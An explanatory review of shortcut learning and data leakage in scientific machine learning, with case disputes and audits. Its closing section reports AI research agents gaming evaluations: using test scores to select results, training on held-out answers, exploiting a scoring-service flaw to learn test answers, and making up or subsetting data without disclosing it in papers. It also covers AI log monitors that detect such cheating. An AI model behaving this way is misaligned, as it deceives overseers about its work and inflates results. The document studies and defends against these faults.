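Explanation methods estimate which inputs a prediction depended on. A heat map highlights parts of an image, and a feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. These methods are good at finding possible shortcuts. A heat map that highlights a copyright tag instead of a horse is a strong reason to investigate. *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* describes networks trained on artificial data in which the researchers had set the rule for whether a molecule would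 bind. Some networks had perfect accuracy on held-out molecules but had learned spurious correlations. The attributions helped the researchers construct molecules that fooled these networks.

A plausible explanation is much weaker evidence, because a shortcut can produce one too. What matters is the ratio

P(plausible explanation | real signal) / P(plausible explanation | shortcut),

and it may be close to 1. For the autism model's heat map, either nerve fibres or cameras could explain a difference at the optic disc. A cue spread across the whole image, such as sharpness, has no location for a heat map to highlight. Feng and colleagues add that many explanations replace a complex model with a simpler approximation, which can be wrong in exactly the unusual cases that matter.

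Bajorath (2025) warns in *From scientific theory to duality of predictive artificial intelligence models* (*Cell Reports Physical Science*) that researchers often fail to separate explanation, interpretation and causality. An explanation identifies the inputs behind a prediction. An interpretation gives those inputs a scientific meaning. A causal claim holds that changing them would change the outcome. The University of Bonn (2025) gives the example of a model that might pick out a car's antenna, although the antenna has no bearing on how the car works. In the isoxazole study, the C3 shift stayed important to the model even though its chemical interpretation reversed.

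In *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*, Mahshook and Banerjee (2026) treated attributions as hypotheses and checked them with quantum mechanical calculations. Their random forest used only chemical formulas to predict spin Hall conductivity, which measures how well a material turns an electric current into a sideways flow of electron spin. Its average error was 114.5 units, slightly below that of two networks that also received the crystal structure.

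The attributions suggested that one input, the share of outer electrons in p orbitals, was partly serving as a marker for platinum, which dominates the high values in the training data. When the pair scrambled that input among the platinum compounds, the input's influence on the predictions fell sharply. They then calculated the conductivity of HgOsPb₂, which contains no platinum, and got 2,703, whereas the model had predicted 717.

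This is good evidence that the model underestimates some platinum-free materials, but weaker evidence that the platinum shortcut is the reason. The training data contain few high values, and models trained on such data tend to underestimate extremes of every kind. None of the forest's predictions for about 40,000 compounds exceeded 2,000. Raising the scores of heavy-element compounds without platinum improved the ranking at only one of four thresholds, where it recovered just one or two of 25 high-conductivity compounds. Mahshook and Banerjee accept that the practical effect is small.

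The audit also turned up a probable error in the training data. For hafnium carbide, the recorded value was 3.62, the model predicted 695 and the new calculation gave 120. The recorded value was about thirty times too low, and the prediction was about six times too high. Attribution alone could not have shown which value to distrust.

### The cheapest test for each mechanism

No single test covers every mechanism, but for each one a fairly cheap test would have given an early warning:

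| Mechanism | Cheapest test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A full grid of reactions lets a model recognise ingredients | Fixed random numbers for each molecule | Score barely changes |
| Decoys differ in structure from binders | Retrain without the protein | Score barely changes |
| Near-copies of test complexes in the training data | Average the most similar training examples | Baseline rivals the model |
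| Pose follows the protein's family, not its pocket | Mutate the pocket | Ligand stays in place |
| Popular conditions or recognisable authors | Popularity baseline or metadata-only model | Rival matches the model |
| Normalisation encodes the diagnosis | Train only on microbes with no reads | AUC well above 0.5 |
| Copying rare cases before the split | Shuffle the answers before copying | Score stays high |
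| Hospitals with different illness rates | AUC within each hospital | Much lower than the pooled AUC |
| Ill and healthy cases from different sources | Train on silence or blank image borders | Score well above chance |
| Signs of treatment or a doctor's suspicion | Use only data from before either | Score collapses |
| Most gene perturbations cause a similar response | Predict the average response | Baseline matches the model |
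| A metric that rewards exaggeration | Multiply every prediction by ten | Score rises |
| Novelty check omits disordered crystals | Search a catalogue that includes them | A known compound matches |

A warning sign in this table is a reason to test the model further, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut. For example, AUC may be low within one hospital because its patients vary less.

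### REFORMS and the evidence on checklists

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist of 32 items in eight groups, which 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. It covers any study that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Researchers who follow it state the population that their claim is about and justify treating their data as representative of it. They describe every transformation of the raw data and explain why the main kinds of leakage do not affect their study. Kapoor and Narayanan had found that earlier checklists did not deal with leakage, and that most served only one field.

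*Science Advances* published the REFORMS checklist in 2024, according to the checklist's Princeton University website. Authors can use it while planning a study, referees can request it, and journals can require it. Studies need not meet every item, since private data, for instance, may make a full reproduction script impossible. Kapoor and colleagues expect the checklist to matter less where predictions are easy to check, as when a laboratory can measure a new drug's properties.

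The checklist makes some shortcuts easier to spot because it shows where the data came from and how the researchers processed them. It does not replace the tests, because a team could describe North and South accurately without calculating the AUC within each hospital.

Little evidence shows that checklists change practice. Kapoor and colleagues cite research showing that checklists improve reporting, which is not the same as preventing errors. Some publishers have adopted them, including JMIR Publications, whose journals all use one for medical prediction models, according to *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*. Yet *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes a review of 216 studies of medical text summaries, which found that 211 did not mention any reporting standard and 192 had a high risk of bias, mainly because of poor documentation.

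Edmunds, Nogoy and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning Standards in Disseminating Machine Learning Research*, say part of the problem is that the checklists are too numerous and complex to use easily in peer review. Their publisher, GigaScience Press, has built one set of recommendations and the accompanying software into its review process. This may get more checklists filled in, but showing that it prevents shortcuts would require comparing how often papers fail tests like those in the table before and after a journal adopts a checklist.

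## How the disputes exposed errors and how they ended

Checklists are meant to catch errors before publication, but in most of the cases so far, outsiders found them afterwards, often by accident. Some were trying to build on the published work, and one happened to be an expert on a single enzyme in a list of 450.

### Enhancers that shared a promoter

A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. An enhancer is another stretch, sometimes far away, that raises the gene's activity when the DNA folds to bring the two together. In 2016, Whalen, Truty and Pollard published a model in *Nature Genetics* called TargetFinder, which predicts which enhancers interact with which promoters. Its inputs were data on chemical marks and bound proteins on the enhancer, the promoter and the "window" of DNA between them. When the data were split randomly into training and test sets, its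 F1 score averaged 0.83 over six cell lines.

Xi and Beer became suspicious of TargetFinder because it needed about 4,000 decision trees to score so well, while a linear model scored about 0.2 (*Local epigenomic state cannot discriminate interacting and non-interacting enhancer–promoter pairs*, 2018). A model with that many trees can memorise a great deal, and memorising promoters helped with this training data because several neighbouring enhancers often interacted with the same promoter and each pair counted as a separate example. If a promoter has seven interacting enhancers and two that do not interact, a model that recognises the promoter and always predicts an interaction is right for 7/9 of its pairs, or 78%. In the two cell lines that Xi and Beer examined, over 92% of pairs involved a promoter with an imbalance of at least two to one between interacting and non-interacting pairs.

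They then sorted the pairs by position on the chromosome before splitting them, so that pairs with shared features stayed together. In one cell line, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.13. The data had one interacting pair for every 20 others, so always answering "yes" finds every interaction with a precision of 1/21, and

F1 = 2 × (1/21) / (1 + 1/21) = 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

Grouping the pairs by promoter did not fully solve the problem, because enhancers on the same side of a promoter also share part of the window.

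Cao and Fullwood, researchers in Singapore, found the same fault while using TargetFinder's data to develop their own method. According to the National University of Singapore press release *Revealing a common deficiency in genetic prediction methods* (2019), they found that random DNA sequence features from the windows predicted interactions well. They traced this to overlapping windows and found inflated scores in a second method, JEME. *Nature Genetics* published their critique in July 2019 and also published a response from TargetFinder's makers, *Reply to ‘Inflated performance measures in enhancer–promoter interaction-prediction methods’* (Whalen and Pollard, 2019).

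By 2022 TargetFinder's makers were using it to teach others about the mistake. *Navigating the pitfalls of applying machine learning in genomics*, a review by Whalen, Schreiber, Noble and Pollard (2022), calls the model's original scores overly optimistic and reports that shuffled measurements gave an equally good model. The team also simulated interaction networks in which every feature was random. With random splits, models learned which members had many partners, which could raise average precision by more than 0.5 in highly connected networks. The team then built a new version of TargetFinder, using pairs of genomic windows as examples and holding out whole chromosomes. They say this version does generalise.

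Whalen and colleagues add that a model can be useful even when its score is wrong, because the most important features were similar under both kinds of split. The general point is true, but the similarity is weak evidence for it. Changing the split mostly changes the test examples and leaves most of the training data the same, so even a model that had memorised promoters would probably have similar important features under both.

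Moore, Pratt and colleagues tested TargetFinder independently in *A curated benchmark of enhancer-gene interactions for evaluating enhancer-target gene prediction methods*. It was the best of the published methods they tried, but only modestly better than a baseline that used the distance between enhancer and gene. On the types of data where it did best, its average precision fell from 0.86 to 0.61 when the team matched the interacting and non-interacting pairs for promoter and distance, though it still beat the other methods. Its inputs therefore seem to carry more information about interactions than Xi and Beer's 0.13 would suggest. Ashraf (2025) reports that, despite the critique, researchers in this field still typically split their pairs at random.

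### A functional trained on half an electron

Chemists use density functional theory to calculate a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons. The calculation needs a formula called a functional, part of which nobody knows exactly, and the usual approximations can fail badly when a bond stretches and breaks. DeepMind trained a neural network to supply the unknown part. In *Science* in December 2021, Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported that the resulting functional, DM21, was much more accurate than four common functionals on a bond-breaking benchmark. Its training data included 1,074 energies for imaginary systems, such as an atom with half an electron. A version trained without them, DM21m, did much worse on the benchmark, and the team concluded that DM21 did better because it had been trained on the imaginary systems.

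Gerasimov, Losev and colleagues (2022), in *Comment on “Pushing the frontiers of density functionals”*, gave a more ordinary explanation. A broken bond leaves behind exactly the kind of atoms that DM21 had trained on. Skoltech's *Scientists doubt that DeepMind’s AI is as good for fractional-charge systems* gives the example of two hydrogen atoms, far apart, with one electron between them. Each atom then has half an electron. In exact theory, a hydrogen atom with half an electron has half the energy of a normal one, or −6.8 electronvolts, so

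E(separated pair) = 2 × (−6.8) = −13.6 electronvolts.

The benchmark follows 11 two-atom systems as their bonds stretch, and DM21's training data included the separated atoms. A model that has memorised the value for one atom can therefore double it to get the value for a fully stretched pair. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that about half of the benchmark implicitly overlapped with the training data. They argued that a test in physics shows how well a model represents reality, whereas a test in machine learning also has to show that the model has not just memorised its examples.

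The critics also found DeepMind's other evidence inconclusive. DM21 beat DM21m on all four systems in another test set, but two of those were also in the bond-breaking benchmark. The other two count somewhat in DeepMind's favour. For a chain of 24 hydrogen atoms, the critics suspected that DM21's calculation had settled on a wrong solution, because DM21m, with default settings, had settled on one that was 44.4 kilocalories per mole less stable than another they found. This evidence is indirect, since they could not get a DM21 calculation for the chain to converge.

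DeepMind's team replied in the same issue with *Response to Comment on “Pushing the frontiers of density functionals”* (2022). The team disputed the critics' analysis, including the 50% overlap, and called their points "either incorrect or not relevant to the main conclusions".

The overlap matters for the claim that DM21 learned a rule that carries over to other molecules, though not for a chemist who only wants the right energy for one of these broken bonds. Gerasimov and colleagues proposed testing the claim by comparing DM21 with DM21m on a new test set unlike the training data. They considered the question open, but they thought well of DeepMind's general approach of teaching a functional exact physical rules through its training data. Adding a different exact case, a uniform gas of electrons, had made DM21m much more accurate on all three of the paper's test sets.

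### A microbiologist reads a list of enzymes

In 2023 Kim and colleagues, a different group from the Mac1 and autism researchers, published a model in *Nature Communications* that predicts an enzyme's function from its amino acid sequence. They split data on 22 million enzymes into training, validation and test sets. They then applied the model to 450 enzymes of unknown function and checked three of the predictions in the laboratory.

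*Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist, had studied one of the enzymes for over a decade and had already disproved the predicted function by experiment. She checked the other predictions and found hundreds of errors. The 450 "novel" results included 135 enzymes (30%) that already appeared in UniProt, a public protein database. One prediction was that an enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli* makes mycothiol, a compound that *E. coli* does not make. The model also assigned the same narrow function to twelve different enzymes.

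Three laboratory checks are weak evidence of the accuracy of 450 predictions. Even if the team had chosen the three at random and all had succeeded, the 95% lower confidence bound on the proportion of correct predictions would be about 37% (0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37). The ordinary test set could not make up for this because it contained enzymes whose functions were known, and enzymes that biologists have not yet managed to characterise are probably less like the familiar ones.

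Thomas calls the 135 known enzymes a case of data leakage. The novelty check certainly failed, as it did for A-Lab's compounds, but the known enzymes would have inflated the model's test score only if the same entries were in both its training and test data. The twelve identical predictions are a different kind of fault, which Thomas attributes to overfitting.

De Crécy-Lagard contacted the paper's authors and the journal, then assembled a team to write a rebuttal. The rebuttal was rejected several times before it came out in 2025.

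### What the critics needed

The table compares these exchanges with four from earlier sections. The months run from a claim's journal publication to its first critique in a journal, though some critics had posted drafts earlier. The table leaves out the drug-binding studies because most of them tested shared datasets or several models at once rather than disputing one particular paper.

| Claim | Who noticed | What they needed | Months | Response | Outcome |
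|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction yields (2018) | A postdoc in another laboratory | Shared data and code | 7 | Authors accepted part and ran stricter tests | The same group later adopted grouped splits |
| TargetFinder (2016) | Two groups examining its data | Shared data and an odd result | About 32 | Authors replied, then used it as a warning | A new model and split |
| Cancer microbes (2020) | Cancer and genomics researchers | Public data and implausible microbes | About 41 | Authors defended the main conclusions | *Nature* retracted the paper after 51 months |
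| DM21 (2021) | Chemists and machine learning researchers | Details of the training and test systems | 8 | Authors rejected the criticism | No agreement |
| Enzyme functions (2023) | An expert on one enzyme | Subject knowledge and the list of predictions | Over 12 | Thomas reports none | A critique in print after several rejections |
| A-Lab (2023) | Materials chemists | Subject knowledge and published X-ray patterns | About 3 | Authors redefined "new" and lowered the count | *Nature* corrected the paper |
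| Gene-perturbation networks (2023–24) | Statisticians and biologists | Public data and code | About 17 | Other researchers blamed the metrics | Still open |

All of these critics had something to inspect, but those who had less reached less certain conclusions, as with the fits that A-Lab's critics made from published graphs. Outsiders can only find faults in work they can examine, so researchers who share the most are the most likely to face a detailed critique. By contrast, Epic's proprietary sepsis model was already in wide use when outsiders first tested it thoroughly. The table is therefore not evidence that papers with open data are worse than others.

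The first clue was often an implausible detail, such as a crustacean virus in adrenal tumours or random sequences that predicted how DNA folds. Spotting one usually takes subject knowledge. For example, a reader has to know some bacterial chemistry to notice that *E. coli* has no use for an enzyme that makes mycothiol. Once someone suspects an error, testing for it can be quick, as it was for the yield paper.

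Researchers first noticed problems through independent datasets mainly in medicine, where they could test a model on patients from another hospital. In the other disputes, they used independent data later, if at all, and it helped them determine how much of the original claim was true, as Genomics England's tumour data did in the dispute over cancer microbes.

### How common leakage is

A handful of disputes cannot show how often published models have such faults. The broadest count is the running list by Kapoor and Narayanan, which draws its 648 affected papers from 41 separate critiques and reviews, including the one by TargetFinder's makers. Twenty of the 41 give both the number of papers examined and the number affected. Added together, they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The rates vary enormously:

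| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Molecular biology, 2012 | 59 | 42 | 71% |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

The law review supplies almost a quarter of the 648 papers, and without it the overall rate falls to 48%. The two radiology reviews are only a year apart, but their rates differ by a factor of three, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which papers the reviewers chose and what they counted as an error.

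The total number of affected papers also depends on such decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 in a 2022 preprint and 294 in the journal version a year later, though both versions covered the same number of fields. They did not sample papers systematically, partly because fields use different names for the same mistakes, which makes the papers hard to search for.

The 55% is therefore not an estimate for science as a whole. Reviewers tend to look where they already suspect trouble, as Vandewiele and colleagues did with the near-perfect predictions of premature birth. This raises the rate, although errors in code that nobody checked lower it. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that their total is a vast underestimate. Most of the fields on their list are medical, and they think this is because medical researchers put more effort into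 checking each other's work.

The count also gives every paper the same weight, whether leakage raised the model's score by a hundredth or accounted for its entire result. It does not cover every kind of shortcut either, since neither the yield dispute nor the disputed crystals appear on the list.

### An audit of one benchmark's first year

Checking every paper that used a benchmark avoids the bias of picking only suspicious ones. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) did this for MassSpecGym, a set of tests for identifying molecules by mass spectrometry. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and measures their masses, and the model has to identify the molecule from the resulting spectrum. The team, which included some of the benchmark's makers, found 26 papers that reported results on it in its first year. At least 18 of them (69%) had problems that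 affected the validity of their conclusions.

One of the worst faults was in the benchmark itself. In one task, a model receives a spectrum and a list of candidate molecules and has to pick the right one. The candidates are written in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule as a line of text. Chemists can write the same molecule in several ways, so that ethanol, for instance, can be CCO or OCC. The correct molecules had kept the spelling of the databases they came from, while a single program had rewritten all the wrong ones. A model could find the answer by looking for the odd spelling. The auditors measured how often three models' first choice was right, before and after they made the spelling uniform:

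| Model | Uses the spectrum? | Original spelling | Uniform spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | No | 99.66% | 8.20% |
| DreaMS with ChemBERTa | Yes | 82.41% | 6.70% |
| Two-stage Chemformer | Yes | 63.89% | 7.60% |

Random guessing scores 3.06%. After the correction, the two models that received the spectrum did no better than the one that did not, so they had apparently learned little from it. The blind classifier still beat guessing because chemists mostly measure spectra for common or easily made molecules, which differ from the average database entry. When the auditors took the first candidate that PubChem returned, they were right 49.98% of the time. Uniform spelling does not fix this bias, and the team considers it an unsolved problem. One remedy is to choose wrong answers, or decoys, with properties similar to those of the right one. Liu and colleagues cite work by Gupta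 and Skinnider in which this reduced a spectrum-blind model to nearly random performance. The history of DUD-E suggests that researchers will need to check the new decoys for other patterns.

Other errors spread because researchers reused each other's software. Several groups had built on the same trained copy of MIST, a network that converts a spectrum into a description of the molecule. In one system that used this copy to generate molecules, the first answer was right 31.75% of the time when the software processed 24 spectra together, but 10.73% when it processed them one at a time. With a newly trained copy, the first answer was right 3.29% of the time. The auditors found a bug in how the software handled batches, but they could not reproduce the high score using the documented training method. They describe the results as consistent with leakage. Agreement between papers is less reassuring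 when their results may all depend on the same file.

Simulated training data can also leak information about the test set. To train a system called FRIGID, researchers used simulated spectra of molecules chosen for their resemblance to the test molecules. They excluded the test molecules themselves, but still used knowledge of them to choose the similar ones. The reported accuracy was 18.29%, and a revised evaluation with a different MIST network gave 9.05%. FRIGID still had the highest accuracy in the corrected ranking.

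The auditors released a repaired benchmark, MassSpecGym 1.5, with corrected software and new training sets. They also recommend that anyone with a new model replace every spectrum with the same constant value and check that performance drops. They say they did not set out to criticise individual papers. This kind of routine audit is easier when researchers share a benchmark and publish their code, and it doesn't depend on a suitable expert happening to read the paper.

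### Rewards, overreach and unfinished arguments

Critics generally get less credit for their work than the people they criticise. Thomas points out that the enzyme predictions appeared in a prestigious journal, while it was hard to find one for the rebuttal, and argues that biology offers no funding or recognition for checking errors. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research showing that papers that don't replicate tend to be cited more than those that do. Delays in correcting an error also let others build on it, as they did with the cancer microbe data.

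Journals can shorten the delay. *Science* published both of its critiques within eight months, each with a reply from the original authors. Gerasimov and colleagues submitted theirs in April 2022, and it appeared by August. Printing a critique and its reply together gives readers both sides, but it also tends to end the exchange before either side has run the test that might settle the dispute.

Critics have incentives too, since an attack on a famous paper attracts attention and some critics, such as the founders of Leash Bio, sell an alternative. The critiques also have weaknesses. Tonkin-Hill's account of the cancer data needed a correction, and Cheetham and Seshadri's random sample of crystals was very small. Xi and Beer concluded from one research group's dataset that local features of enhancers and promoters are not enough to identify interactions, but later results on other data only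 partly support this. Juelsholt might have learned the missing details of the instrument from a short exchange with the MatterGen team before publication.

Authors who resist a critique may have good reason to, because they know their data better than anyone else. In both the yield dispute and the one over cancer microbes, some of the authors' objections were right.

The two sides agreed most easily when the dispute was about a number they could both calculate. With TargetFinder's data, anyone could change the split and see the score collapse, and its developers eventually acknowledged this in print. The disputes that lasted were often about definitions. A-Lab's team and its critics still mean different things by "successful synthesis". DeepMind and Gerasimov's group disagree about what counts as an unfamiliar molecule, and gene perturbation researchers disagree about which metric represents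 a good prediction. More data will not resolve such a dispute unless both sides first agree on what result would count against each of them. The Princeton chemists did something similar on their own when they later tested their model against random features and published the unflattering result.

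## Validating AI systems that run their own research

The audit of MassSpecGym covered 26 papers from one year. A *research agent*, an AI system that plans, codes, runs and writes up experiments with little human involvement, can produce thousands of results in a month. Research agents can make the same mistakes as people, and because they try far more approaches, they are more likely to find by accident a shortcut that nobody knew about.

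### How a research agent works

A typical agent combines a large language model, which writes text and code, with software that runs the code and returns the results. It works in a loop: it proposes an idea, codes it, runs it, scores the result and selects the best attempts to build on. After many rounds, it submits a final model or writes a paper. The faults described in earlier sections can enter at any of these steps:

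| Step | What the agent does | How a false result can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Picks a question, dataset and baseline | An easy dataset or weak baseline flatters any method |
| Code | Cleans and splits the data | Copied cases or a faulty correction carry answers into the inputs |
| Run | Trains a model | The model learns the hospital, the author or the average response |
| Score | Computes a metric | A bug or a poor metric rewards the wrong thing |
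| Select | Keeps the attempts with the best scores | Lucky attempts and shortcuts survive along with real improvements |
| Write up | Reports the final result | The paper leaves out failed attempts and changes of plan |

The loop also helps shortcuts spread. If one of 500 attempts exploits an artifact, it will probably get the highest score, and later attempts will build on it. This can happen even if neither the agent nor the people running it intend to cheat.

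### The best of many honest runs

Selection inflates scores even when there is no shortcut to find. Suppose that an agent trains many models, each of which is truly right 80% of the time, and scores them all on the same 1,000 test cases. The standard error of each score is

σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.26 percentage points.

Each score is an unbiased measurement, and the scores average 80%. But the best of m scores will be about 80% + c(m)σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and c(m) is the expected maximum of m random draws from a standard normal distribution.

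| Runs | c(m) | Expected best score, 1,000 test cases | Expected best score, 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 84.1% | 81.3% |

On new data, the winner would be right 80% of the time, like all the others.

The figures in the table are for runs whose errors are independent. Real runs share test cases and often much of their code, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Real models also differ in quality, and picking the highest score favours the better ones. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 100 independent runs on 1,000 cases will score about 83.4% and have a true accuracy of about 80.5%.

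Agents do not always overfit this way. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents search for good models on eight datasets, using a validation set to compare attempts. Another agent then summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance, even though such a short summary cannot contain many quirks of the validation set.

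The researchers also gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise their validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Rerunning from a short summary identified all the overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones.

This is a useful check for overfitting, but it would not expose a dataset artifact. A fresh agent could follow a summary as short as "Read the mark in the corner of the X-ray" and get the same high score.

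### Four faults in two automated systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. They invented a puzzle that the systems' language models could not have seen: deciding whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. They then set up a separate test for each of four faults.

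The first problem was choosing convenient benchmarks. The researchers offered 20 versions of the puzzle at five levels of difficulty, listed in random order under meaningless names, and asked each system to pick four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs and took the first four on the list in 82% of those. The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in about a third of 1,000 research ideas. When the list showed the best previous score on each version, 47% of its choices were from the easiest level, compared with 18% without the scores.

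To look for leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers, so that a model that had not trained on the test data could not score much above 80% or 70%. They ran each system 20 times and found no sign that either had used the test data in training. However, five of The AI Scientist v2's runs scored above the limit, three of them at 100%. In these runs the system had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either case.

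To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and arranged the errors in the test data so that one would give a worse score. Neither system favoured the more flattering measure, but their choices were still arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one of the measures in all 20 runs when the instructions listed that measure first, but usually reported both when the other was listed first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead.

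The last fault was selecting results after seeing the test scores. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection component five candidate results, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test scores alike. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. A sound selector would ignore the change. Over 200 trials in each condition, the systems chose as follows:

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
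|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore use the test set to choose what to report, which causes the inflation calculated above. Newer language models might do better on the other three tests. They might also learn to ignore test scores, but hiding the scores from them is simpler and more reliable.

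### What a reviewer can find in the logs

Readers of the finished papers would probably not have noticed these faults. To measure how much more a reviewer could find in the full record, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge 200 projects for each fault. Half of the projects had the fault, and the researchers inserted it by hand where natural examples were too rare.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
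|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did about as well as chance. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for research done by AI systems. But a 30% false alarm rate would be a serious problem where faults are less common. If one project in ten had a given fault, only 22% of the flagged projects would have it, by the formula used earlier for the cancer models.

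Newer models still miss a good deal in longer logs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find the exact commands an agent had used to cheat, for example by adding the test set to its training data. The 169 logs had a median of 264 commands and over a million characters, and usually only one or a few commands in each log involved cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 65 out of 100. Every log contained cheating, so the experiment does not show how often these models would accuse an honest agent. Another model had inserted the cheating in 128 of the logs. Natural examples were hard to collect, partly because agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

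An AI reviewer can also catch faults that no score reveals. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had an agent write research problems for other agents to solve. The solvers got top marks on one set, which could have meant that the problems were easy. A reviewer model read the files and found that some of the supposedly neutral evidence gave away the answers, and that a file cited as a book chapter was a copy of a website's home page.

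The same model wrote the problems, reviewed them, graded the answers and was one of the solvers. Any blind spot it had would probably affect all four roles, just as all of A-Lab's safeguards relied on a database with no disordered compounds.

### A month on the Virtual Cell Challenge

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full record of AI agents at work on the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge. The agents worked for 34 days at an estimated cost of $7,703. The contest allowed two submissions a day to its public validation ranking and scored each team's final entry once in a blind test on other cell lines. The agents made 47 official submissions and also ran 4,550 experiments that they scored themselves, using public data as a stand-in for the contest's data.

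Their first entry scored 0.1041 on validation. A simple baseline that averaged responses from related public cell lines scored 0.1081, and the final entry scored 0.2342, ranking 123rd of 1,458 teams. On the blind test, the final entry scored 0.2199 and ranked 102nd of 807. The drop of 0.014 is close to the median of 0.012 among teams that had scored at least 0.2 on validation. Selection may account for only part of the drop, because the blind cell lines were also less similar to the public data. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have been real.

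The agents' own scoring was much less reliable, especially at first. The original version tested entries on two cell lines that closely resembled the training data. It gave 0.33 to an entry that officially scored 0.10, and its correlation with the official scores was 0.24. Switching to a stem cell line raised the correlation to 0.79, but some changes that improved the official score still lowered the agents' score. An agent that supervised the search traced the discrepancy to a dataset artifact. The stem cell data had about 54,000 RNA molecules per cell, compared with 20,000 in the contest's data, so it was less noisy. When the agent randomly discarded the excess molecules, the correlation rose to 0.88.

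Individual comparisons could still mislead, as these examples from the campaign show:

| Day | Change to the model | Change in the agents' own score | Change in the official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gave more weight to similar cell lines | +0.1554 | +0.0242 |
| 9 | Predicted the size and direction of effects separately | +0.04 | +0.0448 |
| 16 | Enlarged the effects specific to each gene | −0.010 | +0.0115 |
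| 21 | Blended predictions gene by gene | +0.0029 | −0.0002 |
| 27 | Strengthened an adjustment to one cell line | +0.0192 | −0.0033 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the result on day 21 to selection. After the agents had tried about 100 variants on the same held-out data, an apparent gain of 0.003 no longer carried over to the official score.

Held-out data also leaked into training. One model trained on the held-out answers and scored nearly as well as a repeat of the real experiment would have, and eleven later variants inherited the fault. In another run, the agents fitted part of a model to the held-out genes. The supervising agent caught these errors, and the system discarded the affected runs and added automatic checks.

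The most valuable human correction was to point out that one of the contest's six metrics was stuck at zero. The metric was zero for any error above a threshold, and it was zero in all 108 complete results from an early run, so the agents could not tell whether a change had reduced that error. The researcher in charge raised this in four messages over three days. The agents then began to track the underlying error directly, which led to the largest official gain of the campaign.

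The researcher sent 178 messages that steered the work, with a median length of ten words. The system followed written rules after being given them once, but needed repeated reminders about how to allocate its effort, including 14 to use idle processors. This was a single campaign with no comparison run, so it cannot show how far the agents would have got alone.

### Keeping the test out of reach

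Without tight limits, agents can find weaknesses that their designers missed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The task was to train a strong model using only the unreliable answers of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

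where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit unlimited attempts, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random starting points, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next generation.

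Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents also found shortcuts in the datasets. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In the programming data, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. Agents also sometimes used a flaw in the scoring service to learn test answers. The team had tried to make the data resistant to such tricks but had predicted none of these. It detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

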